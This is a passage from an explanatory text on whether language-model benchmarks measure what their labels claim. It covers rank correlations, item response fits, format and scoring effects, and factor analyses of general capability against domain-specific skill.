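They first removed eight benchmarks whose rankings were uninformative. On four, the top model scored barely higher than the median one. On the other four, the rankings depended on whether models followed the answer format. For one of these, bAbI, the prompt asked for a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 items required a two-word route such as "west north", and 47 models got all 52 wrong. This left 48 benchmarks for the main analysis.

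Among the capability benchmarks, pairs with the same label had the same average rank correlation, to two decimal places, as pairs with different labels, except for summarization, which did stand apart. So knowing that two benchmarks were both labelled "reasoning", for example, did little to help predict how well they would agree. Safety benchmarks with the same label agreed less than capability benchmarks with the same label. Their average correlation was 0.29 lower, and many pairs of refusal benchmarks or bias benchmarks had correlations close to zero or below it.

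Rankings leave out a lot of information, since two models with the same score may have failed different items. Desai and colleagues therefore also compared individual answers on the 37 benchmarks that mark each item right or wrong. They used the simplest model from item response theory, in which the chance that model $m$ answers item $i$ correctly depends on the model's ability $\theta_m$ and the item's difficulty $b_i$:

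$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_m-b_i)}}.$$

For each pair of benchmarks, they hid 20% of the answers and fitted the rest twice, first with a single ability estimate per model and then with a separate estimate for each benchmark. They used each fit to predict which hidden answers were correct. If the two benchmarks measure different abilities, separate estimates should predict better. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher predicted probability of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

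| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain in AUC from separate estimates |
|---|---|
| Two knowledge benchmarks | 0.002 |
| Two reasoning benchmarks | 0.016 |
| One reasoning, one knowledge | 0.011 |
| Two refusal benchmarks | 0.021 |
| Two over-refusal benchmarks | 0.010 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

If reasoning and knowledge were distinct in these data, the mixed pairs would gain clearly more than either kind of matched pair, but they gain less than pairs of reasoning benchmarks. For refusal and over-refusal, the mixed pairs gain about three times as much as the refusal pairs and six times as much as the over-refusal pairs.

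The capability labels discriminate so poorly for several likely reasons. A larger or better trained model usually knows more and reasons better, which raises all its scores together. Many items also need both abilities. MedQA, for instance, is labelled as knowledge, but its medical exam questions ask for clinical decisions. The labels are also broad, with "reasoning" covering school arithmetic, law-school logic puzzles and filling in missing database entries.

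The test conditions may also have contributed. Desai and colleagues initially limited multiple-choice answers to five tokens (short pieces of text), which would have left most models no room to write out their working. The reasoning questions may therefore have tested reasoning less than they would in normal use.

The average rank correlation between refusal and over-refusal benchmarks is −0.42. Refusal benchmarks contain harmful requests. Researchers designed over-refusal benchmarks to catch models that also refuse harmless requests that look suspicious, so a model that refuses everything gets full marks on refusal and none on over-refusal.

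The result could come from a single tendency to refuse that raises one score and lowers the other, rather than from two separate abilities. The model with one ability estimate can't represent such an inverse relation, so part of the 0.062 may come from the scores moving in opposite directions. The result does show that averaging the two kinds of benchmark would hide a trade-off.

Desai and colleagues repeated the analysis separately for models released before October 2024 and later ones. The capability labels failed to discriminate in both groups, so the older models don't explain the result. They did not remove the general factor, which is a bigger limitation. If that factor dominates the scores, it can hide smaller differences between reasoning and knowledge. The result therefore shows that these scores don't separate the two, but it doesn't show that models lack separate abilities to measure.

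### Format and scoring

Desai and colleagues also tested whether benchmarks agree because they share a format. Using the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, they ran a regression to predict each pair's correlation from whether the two benchmarks shared a label and whether they shared a format. The formats were multiple choice, free response marked by exact match, and free response graded by a language model. Shared format was the better predictor, with a coefficient of 0.275 against 0.138 for shared label. When they reduced the formats to two, graded by a language model or not, the coefficient for shared format rose to 0.526 and the one for shared label fell to −0.058.

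These coefficients probably overstate the effect of format. In the three groups, every benchmark graded by a language model is about refusal, and all but one of the refusal benchmarks are graded that way. A regression therefore can't cleanly separate the effect of grading by a language model from the effect of testing refusal.

The exception is SGBench's multiple-choice refusal test, which ranks models more like other multiple-choice benchmarks than like the free-response refusal tests. The bias benchmarks show a similar pattern. Parts of the same benchmark, such as gender and race, agreed better than different benchmarks on the same kind of bias, with an average correlation 0.72 higher. We would expect the opposite if the benchmarks measured racial bias and gender bias as such.

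An experiment that combines every set of questions with every scoring method avoids the overlap. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, did this for five benchmarks of harmful behaviour and 13 open models. They collected each model's responses once and scored them by all five methods, so any difference between scores for the same questions came from the scoring. ForbiddenQuestions' scoring method classed 97% of responses to that benchmark's own questions as unsafe, while JailbreakBench's method classed about 12% of the same responses as unsafe.

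Changing the scoring method shifted the share of unsafe responses more than changing the questions did, with a median standard deviation of 0.155 against 0.099. Khan and Hadfield-Menell call this difference suggestive because it held for only 8 of the 13 models. They also applied Campbell and Fiske's comparison to ten categories of harm, checking whether each category correlated more strongly with the same category on other benchmarks than with other categories on the same benchmark. Four passed narrowly, including fraud, with correlations of 0.842 and 0.813. Privacy failed, with 0.290 and 0.685, so a model's rank on privacy depended mostly on which benchmark it took.

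### A bias benchmark that behaves like a reasoning benchmark

BBQ is a set of questions about social stereotypes. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that the question can't be answered from the text. A model that answers "John" may be prejudiced, but it may also be bad at noticing that information is missing.

Desai and colleagues compared accuracy scores on BBQ, a bias benchmark, with scores on other benchmarks. The average absolute correlation was 0.15 higher with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). An earlier study had given them reason to suspect this, so they weren't simply searching for the label that fitted best. As a check, they applied the same procedure to OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark, and its original label fitted far better than any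 capability label.

The result matters because developers often rely on BBQ accuracy. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ was the only bias benchmark in the releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. If a new model has a better accuracy score, it may be less biased, read more carefully, or both. BBQ also has a bias score, which measures the direction of the errors. Desai and colleagues did not test whether that score should be relabelled.

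### How release dates inflate correlations

Epoch AI has also compared correlations within and between domains, using 15 benchmarks from its own collection. It sorted them into mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", and required every pair to have at least five models in common. The median rank correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. One paragraph of Epoch's write-up swaps the two figures, but its summary and a separate post, *Benchmark scores are well correlated*, both give the higher figure for benchmarks in the same category.

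So categories do make some difference here, though a small one. Both medians are also likely to be too high as a guide to how well benchmarks agree about current models, because the models being compared come from different years. Suppose two tests each rank six models, two from 2020, two from 2023 and two from 2026. Both tests put every newer model above every older one, but they disagree about which of the two is better in each year. If the ranks on one test are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, the ranks on the other are 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5. Every model's rank differs by one, so

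$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 6}{6 \times 35} = 0.83.$$

Someone choosing between the two 2026 models would get opposite advice from these tests, despite the correlation of 0.83.

In one of Epoch AI's examples, results on the time-horizon benchmark from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Almost any benchmark would rank those two the same way. In another, results on Fiction.liveBench cover only models released since December 2024, so disagreements between benchmarks are more likely to show up. Different pairs of benchmarks have different models in common, so some of the gap between 0.79 and 0.68 could come from which models were tested on which benchmarks.

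Too narrow a range causes the opposite problem. If five models are almost equally good, much of their order is due to chance, and even two excellent benchmarks may disagree. Campbell and Fiske warned that restricting the range lowers correlations, and that restricting it unevenly is worse because it distorts comparisons between traits. It is safest to calculate every correlation on the same set of models, chosen to be of roughly the same generation and quality as the ones in the claim. Desai and colleagues used a common set, but its models ranged from half a billion to 685 billion parameters, so differences in size could have raised their correlations too.

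An evaluator should report these choices because there is no standard procedure for agreement testing. *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (2024), which analysed more than 50 benchmarks, warned that the lack of one could lead to invalid conclusions.

### Same skill, different rankings

Benchmarks can correlate highly on average and still disagree sharply about a particular skill. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) found that a single component accounted for 95% of the variance in a set of cybersecurity scores. Yet two of the benchmarks, CTI-Bench and AthenaBench, ranked the same ten models quite differently on the same kinds of task. Kendall's tau was 0.29 for rating the severity of software vulnerabilities and 0.24 for identifying attackers. A tau of 0.29 means the two benchmarks put only about 65% of model pairs in the same order, compared with 50% expected by chance. The benchmarks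 differed in how they extracted answers, handled alternative names for attackers and calculated scores.

Scoring rules also explain part of the disagreement between GSO and SWE-fficiency, which both test whether a coding agent can make software run faster. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) compared eight systems that had taken both, and the two leaderboards ranked 9 of the 28 pairs in opposite orders. Rescoring the SWE-fficiency results with a rule like GSO's raised the rank correlation from 0.452 to 0.762. Six pairs were still ordered differently, so the tasks or other details must also matter.

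Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026), in *BenchBrowser*, looked for such disagreements across a wider range of skills. Their search tool of the same name takes a description of a use, such as "writing programs", and finds relevant items in more than 20 collections of benchmarks. They ranked eight models on a benchmark designed for each use and again on the items the tool found. Because small sets of items give unstable rankings, they also ranked the models on a random subset of the original benchmark, equal in size to the set of found items, and counted only disagreement greater than that between the subset and the full benchmark.

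For some uses, the two rankings largely agreed, while for others they were partly reversed. The models that came top on a multiple-choice test of knowledge about Hinduism could be close to last on related items from HellaSwag, in which a model has to complete a passage. Diddee and colleagues identify three recurring causes:

- The format or marking changes, as in the Hinduism example.
- The benchmarks interpret the skill differently. One "puzzle" item asks about the order of coloured objects on a desk, while another is a request for help with a crossword.
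- One benchmark tests a skill in isolation and another tests it in context, such as writing a short function as opposed to discussing an algorithm in a job interview.

Some of these reversals may come from the search rather than the benchmarks. One of the HellaSwag items is about how to learn about ancient Hinduism, which does little to test knowledge of the religion. The items for each use had to receive an average rating of at least partly relevant from human annotators, but the annotators often disagreed with each other.

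### What to do when the test fails

Campbell and Fiske list three possible explanations for why two tests of a trait don't agree: neither test measures it well, only one of them does, or the trait isn't a single thing. A correlation doesn't show which explanation is right, so the evaluator has to look at the items and usually run more tests.

Benchmark 4 in the comparison of Models A and B asks for a program that returns the answer. Suppose that across thirty other models, its scores have a correlation of 0.60 with the other three mathematics benchmarks and 0.85 with a programming benchmark. The easiest next step is to vary the format by rerunning the same problems and asking for a plain number. If the correlation with the other mathematics benchmarks rises to 0.80, the format probably caused the low correlation, and the evaluator can use the plain version.

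If it stays at 0.60, the evaluator might relabel Benchmark 4. Its items may mainly test programming, just as BBQ's accuracy score seems to depend on reasoning. The evaluator should read the items to confirm this before changing the label. Relabelling may also leave the original domain without graduate-level problems, since only Benchmark 4 has them.

Sometimes the better response is to split the domain. Suppose several calculation benchmarks agree with each other, as do several proof benchmarks, but the two groups rank models differently. A single "mathematics" score would hide that difference, so separate claims about calculation and proof would be more accurate. Each group needs at least two benchmarks, because otherwise the split could reflect one odd benchmark.

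When there are no further benchmarks to try, the evaluator can narrow the claim. "Model A is better at mathematics" might become "Model A solves more graduate-level problems when it answers with a program". Khan and Hadfield-Menell's results would support a statement about how a model did on a named privacy benchmark with a named scoring method, but not a general ranking of models on privacy.

All of these changes are made after seeing the correlations, so they can fit noise. Four benchmarks form six pairs, and one pair may have a low correlation by chance. Repeating the analysis on models that were not used to choose the changes is a good safeguard.

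Low correlations aren't a failure in a composite score such as the Apgar score, which doctors use to summarise a newborn baby's condition from five signs, including heart rate and breathing. Desai and colleagues point out that the parts of such a composite need not correlate, because nobody claims that they all measure one underlying trait. A score for "ready to work as a paralegal" could be similar. Finding documents, drafting letters and keeping track of deadlines might be unrelated skills in a model, but a paralegal would still need all three. The evaluator then has to justify the choice of parts instead of showing that they agree. They should also declare the composite before seeing the correlations, because otherwise anyone whose benchmarks disagree could call them a composite afterwards.

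## Separating skill in one domain from general capability

Scores on the four mathematics benchmarks used to compare Models A and B could correlate strongly across thirty other models because larger or better trained models do better at everything. In that case, Model A could lead in mathematics only because it is the better model overall.

Researchers use factor analysis to see how much of the agreement between scores is specific to a domain. Psychologists developed the method to study the same problem in people. In 1904, Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed a single general ability to explain this.

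### How factor analysis works

Factor analysis starts from the correlations between benchmarks and looks for a smaller number of unobserved quantities, called factors, that could have produced them. The simplest version has one factor. The analyst standardises each benchmark's scores, so that their average across models is 0 and their standard deviation is 1, and then assumes that the score of model $m$ on benchmark $j$ is

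$$x_{mj} = \lambda_j f_m + e_{mj}.$$

Here $f_m$ is the model's level on the factor. The loading, $\lambda_j$, measures how strongly benchmark $j$ depends on the factor. The error, $e_{mj}$, contains everything else that affects the score, such as an awkward answer format, leaked items or a skill that no other benchmark in the set requires. The errors on different benchmarks are assumed to be unrelated, so only the factor can make two benchmarks correlate. If the factor also has a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between benchmarks $j$ and $k$ is $\lambda_j\lambda_k$.

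For example, in a one-factor model, three benchmarks with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 would have correlations of 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. An analyst starts with the correlations and searches for the loadings that best reproduce them. With three benchmarks, there are three correlations and three loadings, so a fit is usually possible whatever the data. With four benchmarks, there are six correlations but only four loadings, so the model can fail to fit.

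A squared loading is the share of a benchmark's variance that the factor accounts for. In the example, the shares are 81%, 64% and 49%. The rest of the variance is specific to each benchmark.

Each additional factor adds a term to the equation. A useful version for domain-level claims has a general factor $g$, which affects every benchmark, and a mathematics factor $d$, which affects only the mathematics benchmarks. Suppose each mathematics benchmark has a loading of 0.8 on $g$ and 0.4 on $d$. Any two of them then correlate at $0.8^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.80$. A law benchmark with a loading of 0.8 on $g$ correlates at 0.64 with each mathematics benchmark. The difference of 0.16 is the only evidence in these correlations for a mathematical ability separate from general capability.

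When there are several factors, different sets of loadings can fit the same data equally well. The same correlations might fit a general factor plus a mathematics factor, or a mathematics factor and a law factor that correlate with each other. Analysts choose between such solutions, called rotations, mainly by which is easiest to interpret, so two studies can report different factors from similar data.

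Analysts also differ in how much of the factor structure they specify beforehand. In an exploratory analysis, any benchmark may load on any factor, and the analyst names each factor afterwards from the benchmarks that load on it. A confirmatory analysis fixes some loadings at zero in advance, which makes it easier for the data to contradict the theory.

### How many factors to keep

Analysts measure the size of a factor by its eigenvalue, the amount of variance it accounts for. Each standardised benchmark has a variance of 1, so twelve benchmarks have a total variance of 12, and a factor with an eigenvalue of 6 accounts for half of it. An old rule, named after Henry Kaiser, keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, since such a factor accounts for more variance than a single benchmark contributes. But random numbers also produce some eigenvalues above 1.

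In parallel analysis, which John Horn proposed in 1965, the analyst generates many random datasets with the same number of models and benchmarks as the real one, and keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than random data would usually produce. In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), a study of economic benchmarks, only the largest factor passed this test, with an eigenvalue of 9.53 compared with 1.79 for random data.

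Kaiser's rule and parallel analysis can give different results. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) analysed nine models on six benchmarks and found a second eigenvalue of 1.49. Kaiser's rule would keep that factor, but parallel analysis rejects it because random data of the same size can reach 1.92.

The answer also depends on the tasks. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) tested 60 models on 44 tasks. They kept eight factors, using Kaiser's rule and a requirement to explain 85% of the variance, but don't claim that eight is the one correct number. The factors often don't match the usual task labels. For example, GPQA and TriviaQA are both question-answering tests, but GPQA loaded on a factor for graduate-level reasoning and TriviaQA on one for understanding long documents.

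Many studies use principal component analysis (PCA) instead of factor analysis. PCA finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most across models, then repeatedly finds the one that varies most while being uncorrelated with all the previous ones. PCA has no error term, so its components together account for all the variance, including the part specific to each benchmark.

This makes the first component look more important than the corresponding factor. If $k$ benchmarks all have a correlation of $r$ with each other, the first component accounts for a share of

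$$\frac{1+(k-1)r}{k}$$

of the total variance. For five benchmarks with correlations of 0.5, that is 60%, although a common factor would account for only 50%. Five completely unrelated benchmarks would still give a first component of 20%. It is therefore risky to compare these percentages between studies with different numbers of benchmarks.

### Three factors, then one

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) used factor analysis on the results of 29 models on 27 HELM tasks. A rule that balances fit against simplicity suggested three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word). The three factors together accounted for 82% of the variance. BBQ, the bias benchmark, had one of the highest loadings on the reasoning factor. Desai and colleagues later found that its accuracy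 score behaves like that of a reasoning benchmark.

The factor model fitted poorly, as Burnell and colleagues expected with so few language models. Its comparative fit index was 0.70, below the usual minimum of 0.90. Language models with extra training in following instructions tended to score higher on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) but lower on the language modelling factor (−0.50), which suggests that the two factors measure different things.

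A year later, a much larger sample pointed towards a single strong factor. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, removed near-duplicates from a set of 3,862 public models, which left 591. All pairs of their 12 tests were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 in people.

Ilić and Gignac expected to find four broad abilities from the CHC scheme beneath the general factor: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and domain-specific knowledge. That model failed because it produced negative variances, which are impossible. After exploring other structures, they settled on a general factor that affected all 12 tests and a weaker factor for knowledge and reading. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance, compared with 40 to 50% in people.

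Part of that difference may come from the tests. Ilić and Gignac point out that their tests were unusually reliable, which raises correlations, and covered a narrower range than human test batteries. Nine of the 12 came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, so those nine also shared a format.

### Is the general factor just model size?

Both studies also found that larger models, meaning those with more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), tended to score higher on their factors. The correlation with size was 0.54 for Ilić and Gignac's general factor, and between 0.49 and 0.70 for Burnell and colleagues' three factors when they used the logarithm of size.

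Kearns argues that the method is flawed because it leaves out model size. Psychologists can omit such a variable because human test-takers have no parameter count that predicts how well they will do on most tests. For language models, size raises nearly every score. If an analysis includes only the scores, its largest factor will reflect whatever makes most of them rise together, which is likely to be size, even if the analyst calls it "comprehension" or "general ability".

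To test this, Kearns used the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, which range from detecting sarcasm to tracking shuffled objects. The average rank correlation between subtasks was 0.64. Kearns then predicted each subtask's scores from model size alone and correlated the prediction errors. The average fell to 0.48, so size explained some of the agreement between subtasks but far from all of it.

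An ordinary factor analysis of the raw scores produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance the factors explained. As Kearns had predicted, this factor correlated fairly closely with size ($R^2 = 0.47$).

Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, makes two changes. The first is to include size explicitly. For a model with $n$ parameters, the scores are roughly

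$$x = L(w\log n + u) + e,$$

where $L$ is the table of loadings, $w$ is the effect of size on each capability, and $u$ is the part of each capability that size doesn't explain. The second change concerns the shape of the relationship. Scores on a multiple-choice test start at the guessing rate and level off near 100%, so they follow an S-shaped curve as ability rises. Kearns transformed them to straighten the curve.

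Three factors replaced the dominant one, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the explained variance. Kearns describes the largest as simple counting and parsing, the next as reasoning steps and a feel for meaning, and the smallest as multi-step tracking, which appears mostly in the largest models. Kearns concludes that the general factor in earlier work is best explained as a stand-in for model size.

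That conclusion goes too far. Kearns also fitted the S-shaped version without size, and its three main factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as before, so the dominant factor broke up mainly because of the curve. All three factors still rise with size, so they probably correlate with each other, and a general capability could show up in those correlations without having its own factor. A safer conclusion is that an analyst can make a general factor appear or disappear by rescaling the scores.

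Kearns also criticises observational scaling laws. An ordinary scaling law predicts a model's performance from its size or the computation used to train it. An observational scaling law instead uses the first few principal components of the model's benchmark scores to predict its results on other tasks. Kearns argues that the quirks of individual benchmarks end up in these components because principal component analysis has no error term. This is overfitting, since the quirks help reproduce the scores in the analysis but don't help predict scores on a new benchmark.

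Kearns tested the argument by leaving out each of the 19 subtasks in turn and estimating capabilities from the other 18. Kearns then used the lowest 80% of scores on the omitted subtask to estimate how it depended on those capabilities, and predicted the top 20%.

| Basis of the prediction | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities model | 1.156 |
| Principal components | 1.473 |
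| Model size alone | 3.561 |

The structured model beat PCA on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but the difference could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.637$). About 70% of the gap between their averages comes from one subtask, working out when a person was free to do something. The overfitting argument may be right, but this experiment doesn't confirm it. The advantage over model size is much more convincing. Size alone did worse than both other methods on every subtask, so scores on other tasks clearly contain information about a model that its size does not.

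Kearns's solution is also hard to apply to leading models because, as Maimon and colleagues note, the sizes of most proprietary models are undisclosed. Models may also have similar scores for reasons other than size, since many open models are variants of the same few base models. *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* controlled for the base model in a study of over 1,500 models. It still found three linked capabilities, with general problem-solving influencing instruction-following, which influenced mathematical reasoning.

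### General capability and "Claudiness"

In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI looked for principal components in its own collection of benchmark scores, which covers well-known commercial models and more recent benchmarks. The first component accounted for about half the variance. No single domain dominated it, since its weights were all positive and fairly even, with 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, 0.25 for the first three tiers of FrontierMath and 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified.

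The second component was much weaker, and borderline significant under parallel analysis. It had positive weights on tasks where a model acts as an agent, such as operating a computer, and negative weights on tests of vision and on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The five models with the highest values were all Claude models from Anthropic, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, so the post calls the component "Claudiness". Two models with the same general level of capability could therefore differ in mathematics depending on who made them.

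Many of these models lacked scores on some benchmarks. Epoch filled each gap with a weighted average from the five most similar models. This is reasonable, but it assumes that models with similar scores on some benchmarks have similar scores on the rest, which could make the components look stronger than they are.

Epoch offers two explanations for the dominant component. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves the model at all of them. In a "contingent" world, many separate abilities each take their own work to improve, and developers do all of that work for every release because customers want models that can do many things.

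Benchmark scores look much the same whether models have a general capability or separate skills that improve together. Suppose that training on mathematics improves only mathematics, training on law improves only law, and richer developers pay for more of both. Mathematics and law scores will then be strongly correlated across their models. Factor analysis uses only the correlations, so it would find a strong general factor even though neither kind of training helped with the other.

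Psychologists have had a similar dispute for over a century. Krakauer describes the main rivals to Spearman's theory of a single general ability. Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916 that each test draws on a sample of many small processes, so tests correlate when their samples overlap. Later theorists suggested that abilities strengthen each other as they develop. Both theories predict the positive correlations Spearman observed without assuming a single cause.

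Epoch treats Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and the resulting models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers also spend heavily on specialised training data, although they might do so even if the benefits spread widely. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) still lists the question as open. It also reports that models have become better at puzzles from an undisclosed game that their developers are unlikely to have trained them on, which is some evidence against the contingent world.

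More tests of this kind would help, but outsiders rarely know what a model was trained on, so they can't be sure that a task is unfamiliar to it. Epoch also suspects that benchmarks on which top models do badly get more attention, which would make the models look less general than they are. A more direct way to tell the two worlds apart is to train a model in one domain and measure the effect on others.

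The answer affects how far a claim about mathematics extends. In a deep world, Model A's good results in law and programming are extra evidence that it will do well on a new kind of mathematics problem. In a contingent world, those results are little evidence of how it will do on a kind of problem its developer never trained it on.

### Evidence for more than one dimension

Krakauer argues that the general factor has weakened. On four benchmarks (MMLU, GSM8K, HumanEval and MATH, a set of competition problems), the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024. Krakauer links the fall to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

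The 92% comes from eight models and the 64% from four. Four models can differ in at most three independent ways, so the first component would explain at least a third of the variance, and usually more, even if the benchmarks were unrelated. As Krakauer acknowledges, four models are too few for parallel analysis.

A second comparison has somewhat better support. With GPQA Diamond added to the set, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% for seven models in the earlier period to 77% for seven released between April and September 2024. Krakauer attributes this to developers starting to specialise. With such small groups, the drop could also be due to chance. Saturation could also explain it, since it lowers correlations by making noise a larger part of the remaining differences between models. Parallel analysis did not support a second factor in either period.

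*LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a larger sample, the answers of 4,272 open models to 13,232 items, and treats 56 MMLU subjects as separate domains. The median correlation between subjects is 0.916, so a model's general level is usually a good guide to its score in any one subject. But the lowest correlation is 0.489, at which one subject's scores account for only about 24% of the variance in the other's. Some of the low correlations may reflect noise, since the smallest subject has only 91 items. The high ones may partly reflect shared ancestry, because about 98% of the models are community-made variants.

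Xie and colleagues define a general trait as the set of model scores that is closest, on average, to the abilities in all 56 subjects. They then improve the estimates for each subject by pulling its scores towards this trait. This makes sense when a subject has few items and the subjects are known to be similar. However, the resulting physics score is partly based on answers about law and history, so it can't serve as independent evidence that physics ability follows general capability, even though it may be the best available estimate of a model's physics ability.

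A strong general factor is also compatible with very uneven abilities. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) found a single general factor in the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks. They then gave ten models adapted versions of three tests that psychologists use on people, covering abstract patterns, spatial working memory and adjusting to a changed rule. The best models matched or exceeded a small group of people when the test was in text, but did worse when it was in images. On the spatial test, GPT-5 scored 0.631 out of 1 with images alone and 0.989 with added text describing the same situation. The format made no significant difference to people's scores on that test.

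A general factor can coexist with uneven skill across domains because factor analysis concerns differences between models. If every model scored 30 points lower on images than on text, the correlations and the general factor would stay the same. A model with a high general level is ahead of other models on most tests, but it may still be much better in some domains than in others.

The weakness with images has probably shrunk since then, but it hasn't disappeared. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models tasks that people find easy in *Humanity's First Exam*. The top five models got 96 to 98% right on a single attempt, and across all the models, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception.

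### Removing what all benchmarks have in common

To test whether a set of mathematics benchmarks measures anything specific to mathematics, an evaluator can remove general capability from the scores and check whether what remains is still correlated. In the earlier example, two mathematics benchmarks had a correlation of 0.80, of which the general factor accounted for 0.64. Removing that factor leaves 0.16 of shared variance out of the 0.36 remaining in each benchmark, so the residual scores have a correlation of 0.16/0.36, or 0.44. This correlation would be zero if the benchmarks shared only general capability.

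Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between real benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between those in different categories. If general capability accounts for all of the 0.68, the residual correlation within a category is $(0.79 - 0.68)/(1 - 0.68)$, or about 0.34. That would be a modest but useful sign of separate domains, but the estimate is rough, and the two medians come from partly different sets of models.

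Subtracting the first principal component of all the benchmarks, the obvious way to remove general capability, creates negative correlations between the residuals. If $k$ benchmarks have equal weights in the component, their residuals must add up to zero for every model, so a model that scores above expectation on one must score below it on others. The average correlation between residuals is then about $-1/(k-1)$.

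After subtracting the first component from five benchmarks, Krakauer found that seven of the ten correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, and took this as a sign that models gain one skill at the expense of another. But the formula gives an average of −0.25 for five benchmarks, so Krakauer's average is no evidence of a trade-off. Only correlations far from −0.25 are informative, such as the 0.59 between MATH and GPQA Diamond.

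It is better to estimate general capability from benchmarks outside the domain. For mathematics, the procedure could be:

1. Collect scores from a common set of models on the mathematics benchmarks and on benchmarks from several other domains.
2. Set aside a few of the non-mathematics benchmarks for comparison, and estimate each model's general level from the rest.
3. Predict every mathematics score, and every score on the benchmarks set aside, from the general level. Subtract the prediction to get the residual.
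4. Check whether the residuals of the mathematics benchmarks correlate more strongly with each other than with those of the benchmarks set aside.

The comparison in the last step is necessary because any estimate of general capability is imperfect, so some general capability stays in the residuals. Suppose the estimate has a correlation of 0.95 with the true general level. Two benchmarks with loadings of 0.8 on the general factor, and nothing else in common, would still have a residual correlation of about 0.15.

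The effect of release date is simpler to remove, and release dates are public even when model sizes are secret. Krakauer fitted a straight-line trend over time to each of the five benchmarks and analysed each model's distance from the trend. Across 19 models, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, and all ten correlations between benchmarks were still positive. So general improvement over time explains some of the general factor in these data, but not most of it.

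The strongest correlations that remained don't match the usual labels. GSM8K's word problems correlated most strongly with the programming benchmark HumanEval (0.90), and MATH with the science questions of GPQA Diamond (0.86). This is a reason to reconsider grouping GSM8K and MATH together as "mathematics", though the sample of 19 models is small.

All these methods also remove real progress. Suppose that in 2025 developers discover a better way to teach models mathematical reasoning, and every later model benefits. Scores on the mathematics benchmarks will rise together because models have become better at mathematics, but an analysis that removes the effect of release date will treat most of the rise as a general trend. If the discovery also improves programming and physics, removing general capability will hide part of the mathematical improvement too. The benchmarks may therefore measure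 a common mathematical ability even if their residual correlation is low.

Residuals are also noisier than the original scores, because subtracting the general factor removes the variance due to general capability but leaves the measurement error. If error makes up 10% of a benchmark's variance and general capability 64%, error makes up 28% of the residual variance. An evaluator therefore needs data from more models to detect a pattern in residuals than in ordinary scores.

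Residuals are useful for deciding which benchmarks belong together but misleading for choosing a model. Model A averages 70% on the four mathematics benchmarks and Model B averages 65%. Suppose their results in other domains predict 71% for Model A and 62% for Model B. Model A's residual is then -1 point and Model B's is +3 points. Mathematics is a particular strength of Model B, but Model A is still the better choice for similar mathematics problems because its average score is higher.

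## Combining benchmark scores into a domain score

Model A's 70% and Model B's 65% are plain averages, the simplest kind of domain score. Model A scored higher on all four benchmarks, so any other method that counts higher scores in a model's favour would change the size of the gap but not the order. The method can change the order when each model scores higher on some of the benchmarks, or when the models were tested on different ones. Missing scores are normal. The first version of Epoch AI's index used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the scores that a full table would hold.

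### Plain and standardised means

A plain mean is easy to check and nominally gives every benchmark the same weight, but the benchmarks with the widest spread of scores have the most effect on how models rank. Suppose scores range from 20% to 90% on one benchmark and from 70% to 80% on another. The first can change a model's average by up to 35 points and the second by only 5, so the combined ranking will mostly follow the first.

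A standardised mean removes this imbalance. The evaluator standardises each benchmark's scores, as in factor analysis, and then averages them, so every benchmark has the same spread, even if its spread is mostly noise. Suppose the standard deviation is 1 point on a nearly saturated benchmark with 500 items and 15 points on a harder one. A model that leads its rival by 2 points (ten items) on the saturated benchmark and trails by 20 points on the harder one is 2 standard deviations ahead and 1.3 behind, so the standardised mean ranks it above its rival.

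Standardised scores also depend on which other models are included. Adding twenty weak models can widen the spread on one benchmark more than on another, which changes how much each benchmark counts towards the domain score and may reverse the order of two models whose raw scores have not changed.

### Weighted indexes

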